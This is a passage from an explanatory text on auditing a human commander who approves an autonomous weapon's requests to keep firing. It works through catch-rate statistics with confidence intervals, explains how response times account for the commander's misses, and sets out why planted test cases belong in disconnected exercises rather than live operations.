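The commander's true catch rate is therefore probably between 69 and 91 per cent. (Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 67 to 89.) This range is narrow enough to distinguish the commander from one who approves everything, but not from a colleague who caught 43 planted requests. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many planted requests.

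The catch rate means little without the number of valid requests refused, because refusing four-fifths of all requests at random would also catch about 80 per cent of the invalid ones. Suppose the commander refused 19 of the 950 valid requests, or 2 per cent. Refusing 80 per cent of invalid requests but 2 per cent of valid ones shows that the commander was responding to what was on the screen.

Response times help to explain the ten failures. Suppose they divide the planted requests like this:

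| Time before answering | Planted requests | Refused | Catch rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 12 | 3 | 25% | 9–53% |
| 5 seconds or more | 38 | 37 | 97% | 87–99.5% |

Nine of the ten failures came from quick answers. This commander's judgment is excellent when they look at the picture, but about a quarter of the time they hardly look. More training in recognising targets would not help here, but fewer vehicles or more breaks probably would. If the ten failures had taken 20 seconds each, the commander would have studied the picture and misread it, and training would be the better remedy.

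Experts are often fast, but the table shows that this commander's quick answers caught only 25 per cent of planted requests, while slower ones caught 97 per cent. If the two rates had been equal, speed would have been a sign of skill. Reviewers who know both rates can use ordinary response times as a warning. If 60 per cent of the commander's night-shift renewals took less than five seconds, the expected catch rate at night would be only about 54 per cent (0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 97).

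The console should record how long the commander takes to make a first choice, because refusing may require extra steps, and the added time would make a refusal look more thoughtful than it was. Reviewers should also look for unusually slow answers, since the engineer at Red Oak took longer to respond than an alert driver normally would.

The margin of error accounts only for chance variation. If the planted buses are easier to spot than real ones, the audit will overstate everyone's performance, and adding more cases will not correct the bias.

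### Why the false cases belong in exercises

In an airport, a planted image costs a few seconds. In a live weapons system, it could do real harm in several ways.

The vehicle must not act on the commander's answer to a false request, so some part of the system has to keep track of which requests are false and discard the answers. A fault in that part could discard a real refusal and leave the vehicle firing. An enemy who found the channel for inserting false pictures could add buses to the bridge until the commander let the permission lapse. An officer who saw a false picture of the bus could also warn other units or send an ambulance.

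The commander might also come to treat real warnings as tests. If 50 requests in every 1,000 are planted as tests and about one of the rest is really bad, 50 of the 51 bad requests the commander sees will be tests. Some commanders would stay alert because they could never tell which requests were real. Others would see a real bus and think it was probably another test. Even if they refused the request, they might not bother to warn anyone.

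An exercise avoids most of this. The commander uses the same console, and a colleague takes over the live vehicles. Technicians physically disconnect the console from every weapon, because somebody would eventually leave a software switch between "exercise" and "live" in the wrong position. The pictures can come from real recordings, some of them altered. At the earlier rate of one renewal about every 13 minutes for each of 12 vehicles, 1,000 requests would take about 18 hours, or three six-hour sessions.

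People know when they are in an exercise and may pay more attention than usual, as some of Ozdemir and colleagues' engineers did. Dunn and colleagues reduced this problem by making their simulation extremely boring. For long stretches, the engineers had almost nothing to do except report an occasional obstruction, such as a shopping cart on the track. Several said afterwards that they had struggled to stay alert. An exercise for commanders should be just as dull, with mostly valid requests and the bad ones late in the session.

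Armies could then compare exercises with real operations without planting test cases in the real operations. If a commander takes 15 seconds over an ordinary renewal in exercises but four seconds on duty, the catch rate from exercises overstates the rate on duty. Independent reviewers could check this by comparing a sample of the four-second renewals with the stored pictures.
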